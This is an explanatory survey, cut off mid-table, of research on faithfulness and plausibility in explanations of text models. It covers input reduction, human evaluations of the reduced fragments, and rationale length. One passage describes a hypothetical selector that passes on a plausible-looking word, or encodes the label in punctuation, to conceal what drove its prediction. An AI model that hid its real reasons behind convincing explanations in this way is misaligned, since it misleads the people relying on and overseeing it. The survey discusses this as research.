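# Faithful text explanations: whether people can make sense of them, and how automated faithfulness scores compare

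## Two ways to judge an explanation of a text model

An explanation of a text model is meant to show people why the model gave a particular output for a particular text. Some explanations highlight words in the text, and others are sentences that a language model writes about its own answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation: faithfulness (how closely it reflects the model's underlying computation), plausibility (how understandable it appears to users), and utility (how well it helps users reach their own goals). An explanation can do well on one quality and badly on another, and researchers have sometimes measured one but written as if they had measured another.

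### From a prediction to a highlight

A text classifier is a program that takes in a text and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Take a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and give it this invented review:

> The plot drags, but the Danish cast is wonderful.

The classifier returns a probability for each label, say 0.94 for positive and 0.06 for negative. It predicts the label with the higher probability, and that probability is its confidence. Confidence is only a number the model computes from the text, so predictions made with a confidence of 0.94 aren't necessarily right 94% of the time.

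An importance score is a number given to each word for its influence on the prediction. The simplest way to compute one is to delete the word, run the classifier again and measure how far its confidence falls. Suppose that deleting "Danish" lowers the probability of positive from 0.94 to 0.46, which changes the label to negative. "Danish" then scores 0.48. Suppose also that "but" scores 0.06, "wonderful" 0.03, "cast" 0.02 and the other words 0.

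Sun groups several other methods for computing such scores into families. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word inside the model. Surrogate methods fit a simple model that imitates the classifier around this one text, and take the scores from that simple model. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Some researchers use attention weights, which determine how a model mixes information between words. Whatever the method, a single score per word leaves out the joint effect of words. In "not wonderful", for example, the verdict depends on both words together.

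A rationale is the subset of input words offered as the explanation of a prediction. Turning word scores into a rationale requires a rule for selecting words, and Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) use two in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. The first keeps the *k* highest-scoring words wherever they appear in the text, and the second keeps the *k* consecutive words with the highest total score. When *k* is two, the scores above give "but … Danish" under the first rule and "Danish cast" under the second, so the same scores can produce a choppy rationale or a readable one. Many methods are also designed to produce short rationales. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) cite a common definition of a rationale as the shortest part of the input that is enough to predict the same label.

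People can mark words too. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, combines datasets, including film reviews, in which annotators marked the passages that support each label. These marked passages are called human rationales. For the review above, an annotator would probably mark "wonderful" or "the Danish cast is wonderful", but probably not "but".

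### Convincing or accurate

The standard definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about natural language processing (NLP). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They concede that nobody has precisely defined a model's "reasoning process" or how to compare two of them. For word highlights, faithfulness usually has the narrower meaning of how much the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, had already contrasted descriptive explanations with persuasive ones, and worried that tuning explanations to users' preferences would build users' biases into them.

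The invented classifier can show both mismatches. Suppose its developers trained it on reviews in which films with Danish actors nearly always earned praise, so that "Danish" became its main cue. An explanation that highlights "wonderful" looks sensible to a reader, but the classifier still returns positive when "dreadful" replaces "wonderful", so the highlight is plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting "Danish" is faithful, because replacing it with "Swedish" flips the label, but it is implausible, because no reader would accept an actor's nationality as a reason for calling a review favourable.

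The "Danish" highlight looks odd because the classifier behaves oddly. Anyone checking the classifier for faults needs this explanation, but a researcher who kept only the explanations that people approve of would discard it. If the classifier had depended on "wonderful", highlighting that word would have been faithful and also made sense to people. But an explanation can most easily do both when the model already behaves as people expect, and people learn the least from explanations in those cases.

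Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful. If they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude correct labels supplied by people, because a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a test built on correct labels brings in ideas about what the model should have done.

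An explanation can help people make better decisions without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model when the highlights look sensible and distrust it when they do not. Their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would accurately show what the prediction depended on.

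Faithfulness is still a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

### Why a faithful explanation may not be understood

Just as people can approve of an unfaithful explanation, a faithful one can tell them little about why a model made its prediction. Some systems are built to guarantee a kind of faithfulness. A selector picks words from the text, and a predictor sees only those words and outputs the label. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received no other input. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an example in which the word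 "Iran" in a film review triggers the selector to choose, in effect, a negative label and pass on only the plausible-looking word "disappointed". The selector could even use the highlight as a code, with commas for one label and full stops for the other. The guarantee holds in both cases, but the reader doesn't learn what drove the prediction.

For the same reason, they dislike the term "rationale", which attributes the selection of words to a human intent that the model may not have. The term is still in use.

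Readers can also misunderstand an explanation that conceals nothing. A highlight on "Danish" shows that the word mattered but not how. A reader might conclude that the classifier favours foreign films, or Scandinavian ones, or any review that mentions nationality, and would predict different behaviour in each case. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) also distinguishes the importance that a coloured display communicates from the importance that readers take away from it. A high faithfulness score describes only how the highlight relates to the model, not how readers interpret it.

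### Four measurements that go by the name of plausibility

Researchers have to involve people to find out whether readers can make sense of an explanation. Their methods differ more than the shared word "plausibility" suggests. They measure overlap with human rationales, collect ratings or preferences, have people do the task from the rationale alone, or have people predict the model's output.

Once annotators have marked the texts, a program can compare the model's rationale with the marked words without another human reader, and can give credit for partial matches. High overlap shows that the highlight falls where people find the reasons for a label, but DeYoung and colleagues point out that it does not show that the model relied on those words. For the review of the Danish cast, "wonderful" would score well on overlap and "Danish" alone would score worse, even though "Danish" is the more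 faithful explanation. Overlap is also only a rough guide to plausibility. Annotators often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify a label, so a highlight on a good phrase that nobody marked loses points. And when a classifier gets a review wrong, the human rationale supports a label that the classifier did not predict.

Ratings and preferences do come from people who have seen the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest showing people pairs of explanations and asking which is better. Jain and colleagues have readers grade on a five-point scale how easy a rationale is to read and understand. These answers record an impression, and which impression depends on how the question is worded. "Danish cast", for example, is easy to read but a poor justification for the label. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating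 Explainable AI*, have users rate how well an explanation reveals the reasons for the model's behaviour. This sounds closer to faithfulness, but users who cannot inspect the model can only report whether the explanation *seems* to reveal those reasons.

Having people do the task from the rationale alone measures their performance instead of their opinion. Shen and colleagues replace every word of a film review outside the rationale with ellipses of random length, so that participants can't infer the review's length, and ask them to guess whether the full review is positive or negative. People guess better when they see more words of any kind, so the study includes a random baseline in which participants see an equal number of randomly chosen words. Beating this baseline shows that the rationale's words carry information a person can use. Someone who sees "wonderful" will guess positive, while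 "but … Danish" gives almost no clue. However, a person may guess correctly just by knowing English, without understanding the classifier. The study can't separate these two explanations because it uses only reviews that the model labelled correctly, so the review's true label always matches the model's prediction.

The remaining measurement, predicting the model's output, does separate them. In what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must say what the model will output, "regardless of the true output". In the counterfactual version that Hase and Bansal use, the person sees a text, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an edited text. If the edit replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful", the film classifier still returns positive. Highlighting "Danish", an explanation readers would reject, gives a person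 grounds to predict this, whereas a person who saw "wonderful" highlighted will answer negative.

This makes prediction of the output the most informative of the four about whether someone understands the model, provided the experimenter closes off the easy ways to succeed without understanding. Hase and Bansal list several precautions:

- The texts on which people are tested must differ from the texts whose explanations they saw, or the explanation may simply give the answer away.
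- People must also make predictions without explanations, for comparison.
- The test needs a balance of cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, so that nobody can succeed by giving the true label.
- People must answer every item, which stops an explanation that applies to very few texts from looking good.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, extend the point about true labels. When a model mostly agrees with people, people can predict it from their own beliefs and ignore the explanation. They propose including models that behave unlike people, such as a question-answering model trained to follow a crude rule about word positions. Replacing the person with a language model is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can also bypass the explanation.

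Researchers disagree about where this last measurement belongs. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, classify it as plausibility, along with overlap with human rationales. Sun counts it as utility. Jacovi and Goldberg mention forward simulation while discussing how the field defines faithfulness, as a way to check whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. This is understandable, since it is the only one of the four measurements that concerns the model rather than the text or the reader's opinion. Given this disagreement, readers can learn little from a reported "plausibility" result unless they know what the participants did.

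### Texts unlike any the model has seen

Because people cannot confirm that an explanation is faithful, researchers usually test the model directly by altering the text and observing how the output changes. They may check whether the rationale alone preserves the prediction (sufficiency), or how much the prediction weakens when they remove the rationale (comprehensiveness). Both tests run the model on artificial text.

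An out-of-distribution input is one that differs markedly from the data on which developers trained the model. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes the danger as overconfident predictions on such inputs. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing language models, turns ordinary text into out-of-distribution text by misspelling words, adding extra spaces or swapping modern words for Shakespearean ones. A film classifier cannot abstain, because its two probabilities must add up to one for any text, and nothing in ordinary training pushes them towards an even split when the text is strange.

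So if a model's confidence changes after words are removed, the missing words may have mattered, or the remaining text may be so unusual that the output is unreliable. Steady confidence is ambiguous too, since a model can stay confident even when repeated word removal has left a nonsensical fragment. The doubt grows as more words are removed. "The plot drags, but the cast is wonderful" is still an ordinary sentence, so the invented score of 0.48 for "Danish" is fairly easy to interpret. A confidence of 0.94 on "But Danish" would be much harder to interpret, because nobody would write that as a review.

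## How iterative word removal works and what it leaves

Most word highlights show the words with the highest importance scores. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, instead deleted the words with the lowest scores, one at a time, for as long as the model gave the same answer. They called this input reduction. If the scores are right, the words left at the end, the reduced input, should be the ones the prediction depends on, and a reader should be able to recognise them as a reason for it. In practice, the procedure often left one or two words that made no sense as a reason for the prediction.

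### The algorithm

Input reduction starts with a trained model, a text and the model's prediction for that text. The correct answer plays no part. The procedure then repeats three steps:

1. Compute an importance score for every word still in the text.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shortened text. If the prediction is the same, go back to step 1. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

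The score, called the leave-one-out score, is the same as in the invented film review. Write x for the current text, xᵢ for its i-th word, y for the label the model originally predicted, and f(y | x) for the probability the model gives that label. The score is then

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

A negative score means the model becomes more confident when the word is removed. In the film review, "The", "plot", "drags", "the" and "is" all score 0, so one of these is removed first and "Danish" stays for now.

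Step 1 is repeated after each deletion because words' scores change as their neighbours are removed. Feng and colleagues give the example of the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the first deletion, "advertisement" had the highest score among the remaining words. After the second, it had the lowest, so it was removed next. A single ranking made at the start would not have shown this change.

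Exact scores are slow to compute. A ten-word question needs ten runs of the model for the first deletion, nine for the second and so on, or 55 runs to delete every word. Feng and colleagues therefore use a gradient method to approximate the scores. Multiplying each number in a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) by its gradient and adding up the products estimates how far the confidence would fall if the whole embedding shrank to zero. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every word. Because the estimate is linear, it is reliable only for small changes, and losing a word is not a small change. Even so, Feng and colleagues report that the gradient method selected the same words for deletion as the exact scores.

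Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can miss the shortest reduced inputs, so they added beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions of a text at once and may delete any of the few lowest-scoring words from each. They allowed five candidates at a time, and fewer once the text had shrunk below eight words. The reported lengths come from this search, so they may be shorter than what always deleting the lowest-scoring word would produce.

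Even beam search does not guarantee the smallest possible result. A nine-word review has 512 possible subsets of words, and the number doubles with each extra word. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that finding the smallest subset that preserves a neural network's prediction is NP-complete, even when a fixed filler replaces all the other words, so no known efficient method always finds it. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, distinguish the smallest subset from an irreducible one, from which no single further piece can be removed. An irreducible subset may not be the smallest. Suppose a favourable review includes the phrase "not terrible". If deleting either word alone turns the prediction negative, a procedure that removes one word at a time will keep both, even though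 deleting both could leave a text that is still clearly favourable.

### One question, step by step

Feng and colleagues ran their main experiments on tasks with two-part inputs and shortened only one part. In SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the model receives a paragraph and a question and must pick out the stretch of the paragraph that answers the question. They shortened the question. In SNLI, the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened the hypothesis. In VQA, which asks questions about images, they shortened the question.

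Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) explain in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* that shortening the paragraph in SQuAD would not work. The possible answers are stretches of the paragraph, so deleting words from it also deletes possible answers. The procedure could eventually delete everything except the predicted answer, leaving the model nothing else to choose.

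The best-known example uses a paragraph about where two American football teams stayed and practised before the Super Bowl. According to the paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model outputs one probability for where the answer starts in the paragraph and another for where it ends. At every step below, its answer is "Stanford University".

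| Question | Start | End | Next word to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the (first) |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
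| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

Iterative removal deletes "Broncos" first. No person could then answer the question, because the paragraph names a practice ground for each team and the question no longer identifies the team. But the product of the start and end probabilities, which the model uses to choose an answer, rises slightly, from 0.80 to 0.81. A leave-one-out highlight on the original question would therefore leave "Broncos" unmarked. Feng and colleagues rightly blame the model rather than the score. The highlight would be accurate, because this model hardly used the one word a reader would consider indispensable.

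They describe the model's confidence as high throughout this reduction, but it stays high only up to the sixth version. Removing "Where" lowers the product from 0.84 to 0.20. The procedure continues because its stopping rule checks only whether the answer is the same. A rule that also required steady confidence would have stopped at "Where did practice Super?", which is hardly more informative.

In another example, a paragraph states that John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, and that Tesla spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction reduces the question to the single word "did", but the model still gives the correct answer, and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91.

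Some reduced inputs keep a meaningful word. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a black shirt and the hypothesis says he is wearing a blue one. The hypothesis shrinks to "blue", the word that contradicts the premise. In another, the premise is "trucks racing" and the hypothesis "there are vehicles" shrinks to "are". The model still predicts entailment, even though "vehicles", the word the premise supports, is gone. The same procedure on the same model can produce either kind of result, and the model's output does not show which.

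### How short the inputs become

With beam search, the reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The models are as accurate on these as on the full inputs, but only because the procedure rejects any deletion that changes the answer. It doesn't prevent the models' confidence from falling, yet confidence fell only slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis and for quiz questions, where the model receives a single text.

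These models dated from before the spread of large pretrained language models, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text before being trained on a particular task. Longpre and colleagues tested two pretrained models, BERT and XLNet, on six question-answering datasets. Pretraining made almost no difference to how much of a question remained, although pretrained models tend to produce more trustworthy confidences on unfamiliar inputs and so might be expected to need more of the question. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.54 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet. HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, shrank from 18.96 tokens to 2.07 and 2.55. No dataset averaged more than 2.65 tokens after reduction.

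On SQuAD, BERT's confidence was higher on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases. This is partly a result of the search, which at each step makes the deletion that keeps confidence in the original answer highest. Repeating this many times tends to find fragments on which confidence happens to be very high. When Longpre and colleagues cut SQuAD questions to the same lengths by deleting words at random, BERT's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, fell from 87.74 to 26.42. The reduced questions are therefore unusual in preserving the answer, even if a reader cannot see why.

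Longpre and colleagues also report that the most common reduced question on SQuAD is the empty string, at 40%, but they don't say for which model. In those cases the explanation is empty because the model gives the same answer from the paragraph alone. The next most common reduced questions are "what", "?", "who", "how" and "when". The 40% is hard to reconcile with their other results. Their randomly cut questions have the same lengths as the reduced ones, so every empty reduced question should have an empty random counterpart. Yet the two match exactly in fewer than 2% of cases for each of the three models they compare. Perhaps they left empty questions out of that comparison. Until someone resolves this, the average lengths are the safer evidence.

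How much text survives also depends on what replaces the removed words. Feng and colleagues close the gaps, so the remaining words move together. Bassan and colleagues filled the gaps with either random words or BERT's mask symbol, a placeholder from its pretraining. They applied two earlier methods, SIS and Anchors, to BERT's predictions on film reviews. Both methods look for a small subset of words that is sufficient to preserve the prediction. SIS kept an average of 22.57% of each review, and Anchors kept 1.12%. The Anchors subsets preserved the prediction in 89.1% of reviews when random words filled the gaps but in only 39.6% when mask symbols did. A subset can therefore be sufficient under one removal method and insufficient under another, so a description of the words a prediction needs is incomplete unless it includes how the other words were removed.

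### Removing the important words first

Iterative masking works in the opposite direction from input reduction. It takes a word ranking that an explanation method has already produced, hides the most important word, then the next, and records how the prediction changes. This tests an existing explanation, whereas input reduction uses scores to find one. If the ranking is good, the model's confidence should drop early, because the words the model relies on are hidden first.

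In the example of the invented film classifier, suppose words are hidden by deleting them, and one explanation ranks "Danish" first while another ranks "wonderful" first. Deleting "Danish" flips the label, but deleting "wonderful" barely lowers the classifier's confidence, so iterative masking favours the first explanation after one step. Input reduction would instead start by removing the least important word, such as "plot", and would not compare the two explanations.

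*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a test with only one removal, which deletes a chosen part of a prompt, such as a hint that names one of the answer options, and measures how much the model's output changes. This shows whether the deleted part mattered but does not rank the other words.

Iterative masking and input reduction both end with strange text, but a researcher can give less weight to the later steps of iterative masking, while the result of input reduction is the last and strangest text. Input reduction also keeps only versions that preserve the model's label, so using the same removal method to test whether the remaining words are sufficient for that label only repeats the check that selected them.

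Deleting a word also shifts the position of every later word, and input reduction does this again at every step. Language models take word positions into account, so part of the effect of a deletion may come from that shift. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) scores the words of a prompt by leaving each one out, then examines them from the highest score down to find irrelevant words that still influence the output. To suppress such a word without shifting the others, the method blanks it out inside the model and leaves its place occupied.

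### Close equivalents for language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply the same idea to language models. They delete parts of the model's written reasoning, or of the examples and instructions in its prompt, mostly to shorten the text rather than to explain an answer. None repeats the original experiment of cutting down a question until the answer is about to change.

The closest method is the greedy pruning in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (Singh and Hakkani-Tür, 2026). A model first writes out its reasoning and answer to a problem. The procedure then tries deleting each token of the reasoning, removes the one whose deletion least lowers the joint probability of the remaining reasoning and the answer, and rescores the tokens that are left. It repeats this until the reasoning reaches a preset length. On school arithmetic problems, it kept equations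 and numbers longest and removed pronouns early. The rankings also changed as the text shrank, as the ranking of "advertisement" did in the QuickBooks question. Updated scores therefore predicted the next deletions better than scores from the full text. Removing 30% of the tokens from about 8,000 solutions, each roughly 250 tokens long, took about 20 hours on eight high-end processors.

At that level of removal, a language model grading the shortened reasoning found mostly surface damage. This is weak evidence about human readers, and even weaker evidence about the one- or two-word remnants of input reduction. Singh and Hakkani-Tür do not determine when people can no longer follow the text, and they do not present their rankings as faithful explanations of how the model computes its answer.

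Chowdhury and Manocha delete whole reasoning steps and check that the answer stays the same. Across six benchmarks they could remove 46% of the steps on average, and the shortened reasoning kept the original answer in 86% of cases. On school arithmetic, GPT-5's reasoning shrank from an average of 9.8 steps to 3.8 and kept the answer in 96% of cases. A strictly applied stopping rule would keep every answer, so these results are somewhat looser than those of input reduction. With half the steps gone, deletion guided by scores kept 79% of answers on average, compared with 47% for random deletion. When they also required the model's probabilities to stay close to their original values, they could remove only 34% to 39% of the steps, depending on how close the match had to be. The answer can stay the same while the model's confidence changes, as happened at the end of the Broncos path.

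Whole steps and longer chunks remain more readable than scattered words, so the size of the deleted unit affects how well a reader can understand the result. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) tried deleting large chunks first, then smaller ones. They used delta debugging, a software-testing technique for finding the smallest input that still triggers a fault. They shortened a single worked example of 1,749 characters, which showed language models how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They left the new requests whole and accepted a deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas for two test cases.

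On average, 65.3% of the prompt's characters were unnecessary for the six models, ranging from 38.4% in one run of Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% in one run of Llama-3.3-70B. Labels such as "P1" were removed less often than prose notes on how one request related to the next. Other models averaged under 50% accuracy with the shortest reduced prompt, about 29 tokens from Llama-3.3-70B, but 96.7% with a longer one, about 90 tokens from the smaller Gemma-2-9b. These results come from only one example, so they can't establish which parts of prompts matter in general, but they show that a heavily reduced text can become specific to the model that produced it.

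A simpler variant scores the words only once and removes the lowest-scoring ones. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) reports that most models performed as well on four tasks with 20% of the prompt removed this way as with the full prompt. Input reduction removes far more, about 80% of a SQuAD question.

Deleting words can even improve a language model's performance. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) removed words from prompts to raise accuracy over a whole set of problems, without requiring any single answer to stay the same. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 81.5% on a set of arithmetic problems with an instruction to reason step by step, and 86.7% when that instruction was cut to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". Deleting words in different random orders produced different prompts with different accuracies. The broken sentence left by such a search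 is therefore one of several possible results, and another may contain the words it is missing.

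## Whether people can use the words that remain

A few striking examples can't show that readers find reduced inputs such as "did" nonsensical. Feng and colleagues therefore gave reduced inputs to crowd workers, and Longpre and colleagues later repeated part of the test with newer models. Readers did much worse on the reduced inputs than on the originals, but the drop varied widely between tasks. Other studies that varied the length and layout of rationales help explain what readers were missing.

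### Answering from a reduced input

For each of their three tasks, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They showed the original inputs to one group of workers and the reduced inputs to another. Both groups did the same task as the model, either answering a question about a paragraph or image or deciding how a hypothesis related to a premise. The model would score 100% on either version.

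In a second experiment, workers saw the original input and two shortened versions of equal length, one produced by input reduction and the other by random deletion. They chose the version they preferred, and the last column shows how often they chose the one from input reduction.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Reduced preferred to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
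| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |

Accuracy fell steeply on SQuAD, VQA and the entailment examples, but hardly moved on neutral examples. On entailment it ended below the one in three that random guessing among the three labels would give. A reader who can make nothing of a fragment such as "are" will naturally answer "neutral", because the fragment neither follows from a premise nor conflicts with it. That answer is right when the true label is neutral and wrong when it is entailment, which would explain both results. The neutral fragments were therefore probably no easier to understand.

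Shortened contradiction examples made more sense, perhaps because one clashing word can be enough. In one, the premise describes a man adjusting dials, and the hypothesis "a man is sleeping" shrinks to "sleeping", but a reader can still see the conflict. In another, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrinks to "dancing". The model still predicts contradiction, but a reader would say that "dancing" follows from the premise.

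Feng and colleagues describe the preferences as almost fifty-fifty and conclude that the reduced inputs look nearly random to people. This conclusion is fair for every task except VQA. If each of the 200 examples contributed one independent choice, chance alone could shift an even split by about seven points either way, and by more within a single SNLI class. The 61.60% for VQA lies outside that range. Some of the reduced VQA questions are easy to understand beside the image. For example, "what is the man riding" becomes "man riding", and the answer is an elephant. Others, such as "cars" for "are the cars lights on", don't show what is being asked, although a reader who guesses yes or no will be right about half the time.

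Longpre and colleagues had people answer several versions of 100 SQuAD questions. This time the reduced questions came from the pretrained models BERT and XLNet, and the comparison included questions cut to the same lengths by deleting words at random. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the correct one, a stricter measure than F1.

| Version of the question | Exact match | F1 |
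|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reduced, BERT | 32.0 | 41.6 |
| Reduced, XLNet | 26.0 | 37.6 |
| Randomly shortened | 17.0 | 26.5 |

People can answer some questions correctly even from random words, because a short paragraph contains only a few names, dates and places that anyone would ask about. They did somewhat better with reduced questions. Exact match was fifteen points higher with BERT's reductions and nine points higher with XLNet's. With 100 questions, the first gap is unlikely to be luck, but the second could be.

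One of their examples suggests where the lead comes from. The paragraph describes a site with three cinemas, including the Classic, the last surviving news cinema in the United Kingdom. The question asks for the name of the country's sole remaining news cinema, and it is reduced to "news". A reader who looks for "news" in the paragraph will find it next to the right answer, which wouldn't happen with "of", even though the word is nonsensical as a question, as Longpre and colleagues say.

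They also conclude that pretraining did not make the fragments easier for people to interpret. Their comparison with the older model contains a slip: it lists Feng and colleagues' 31.7 as exact match, next to BERT's 32.0, when the original figure is an F1 score. The matching figure for BERT is 41.6. That ten-point difference doesn't show an improvement either, because the two studies used different readers and questions, and the later readers also scored higher on the original questions. Measured against their own scores on the originals, readers kept 46% of their F1 with BERT's fragments and 39% with the older model's. Pretraining may have helped a little, but the fragments remained far from usable. (In both studies, readers did better with fragments from models retrained to be less certain about such inputs.)

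People can still use a text when many of its words are missing. For *PALRACE* (2021), a reading comprehension dataset, Chinese university students marked the words in a passage that mattered for answering a multiple-choice question. They knew that a later session would test them on masked passages showing only marked words, and that their bonus depended on the result. At least a week later, they answered 73.41% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test was easier than Feng and colleagues' because the question and options stayed whole, and because students had marked some of the passages themselves and might remember them. Still, people who choose words with a reader in mind can leave out much of a passage and keep it useful, whereas input reduction chooses words only for their effect on the model.

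### Where reduced inputs made more sense

*Adapt or Get Left Behind* (Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues, 2019) got much more readable results from input reduction. It applied the method to aspect-target sentiment classification, in which a model classifies a sentence as positive, negative or neutral about one thing it mentions. The researchers compared a standard BERT model with versions given further language training on restaurant or laptop reviews, and used the reduced inputs to work out why the models disagreed.

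For "The staff should be a bit more friendly", the standard model predicts a positive opinion of the staff, and the word that remains is "friendly". The restaurant version correctly predicts a negative opinion, and the word that remains is "should". A reader can see from these words that the standard model relied on the pleasant adjective and missed that "should be" makes the sentence a complaint. Another sentence says that a friend had a burger and the writer had "wonderful" blueberry pancakes. Two of the models predict a positive opinion of the burger, and the word that remains is "wonderful". They seem to have applied the praise for the pancakes to the burger.

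Rietzler and colleagues report that most of the reduced inputs they discuss allow a meaningful interpretation. This is their own reading of eleven sentences, chosen to illustrate errors and disagreements and shown in full with the remaining words underlined. They did not show the fragments to readers who had never seen the full sentences. The set includes a reduced input that is hard to interpret, from a review saying that a laptop's display makes pictures taken years ago look "jaw dropping". The laptop version correctly predicts a positive opinion, but the only word left is "took".

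Several features of the task probably helped. The procedure never removed the words naming the subject of the opinion, so readers always know that it concerns the staff or the burger. In the Broncos question, the team's name was the first word to go. Opinions also often rest on a single adjective that makes sense alone, whereas readers need several words to understand a question. This can't be the whole explanation, since Feng and colleagues report that ordinary sentiment analysis gave results similar to their other tasks. The search methods also differed, as Rietzler and colleagues always deleted the lowest-scoring word, while Feng and colleagues used beam search to find the shortest fragments, which they expected to be the most meaningless. Nobody has separated these influences, for example by running the same sentiment task with and without the protected words and showing both results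 to new readers.

### How many words readers need

A fragment of one or two words gives a reader little information. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the difference in length may alone explain why people find reduced questions uninterpretable. Shen and colleagues tested the effect of length most directly, using LimitedInk, a model they built that can produce a rationale of any chosen length.

LimitedInk is a selector-and-predictor system. Its selector gives each word of an n-word text a mark mᵢ, ideally 1 if the word is in the rationale and 0 if it is not. Two penalties shape these marks during training:

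λ₁ Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| + λ₂ ‖sort(m) − m̂‖

The second penalty controls length. It sorts the marks from smallest to largest and compares them with a target m̂ made of n − k zeros followed by k ones, so it is lowest when exactly k words are selected. The first penalty favours continuous phrases by counting how often the marks switch between 0 and 1 along the text. In the review of the Danish cast, "but … Danish" and "Danish cast" have the same length penalty because both contain two words. But the marks switch four times for "but … Danish" and only twice for "Danish cast", so training favours "Danish cast". λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty relative to accurate prediction.

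The selector also samples its k words as a set instead of deciding on each word separately. This is meant to prevent it from choosing "life-affirming" while ignoring a "not" before it. Shen and colleagues trained five versions, for rationales of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text. On film reviews, the best version predicted the label with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that read the full text. Because of this result and reasonable agreement with human rationales, they treat LimitedInk as typical of such systems.

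For the human study, Shen and colleagues took 100 film reviews and prepared ten rationales for each, five from LimitedInk and five random ones of the same lengths. The random rationales had as many separate segments as LimitedInk's did on average, so they were not just scattered words. Someone who saw the same review at several lengths would gradually learn its contents, so the researchers divided the workers into ten groups and showed nobody the same review twice. In each task, a worker saw rationales for five reviews, one at each length, guessed whether each review was positive or negative, and rated their confidence. Of 200 qualified workers, 110 took part, and they completed 1,169 tasks.

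With 10% rationales, accuracy was 0.61 with LimitedInk's words and 0.63 with random ones. The results changed with longer rationales. The scores below are F1 scores for guessing each kind of review, which combine the share of guesses that were right with the share of reviews of that kind that people identified.

| Share of the review shown | Negative, LimitedInk | Negative, random | Positive, LimitedInk | Positive, random |
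|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
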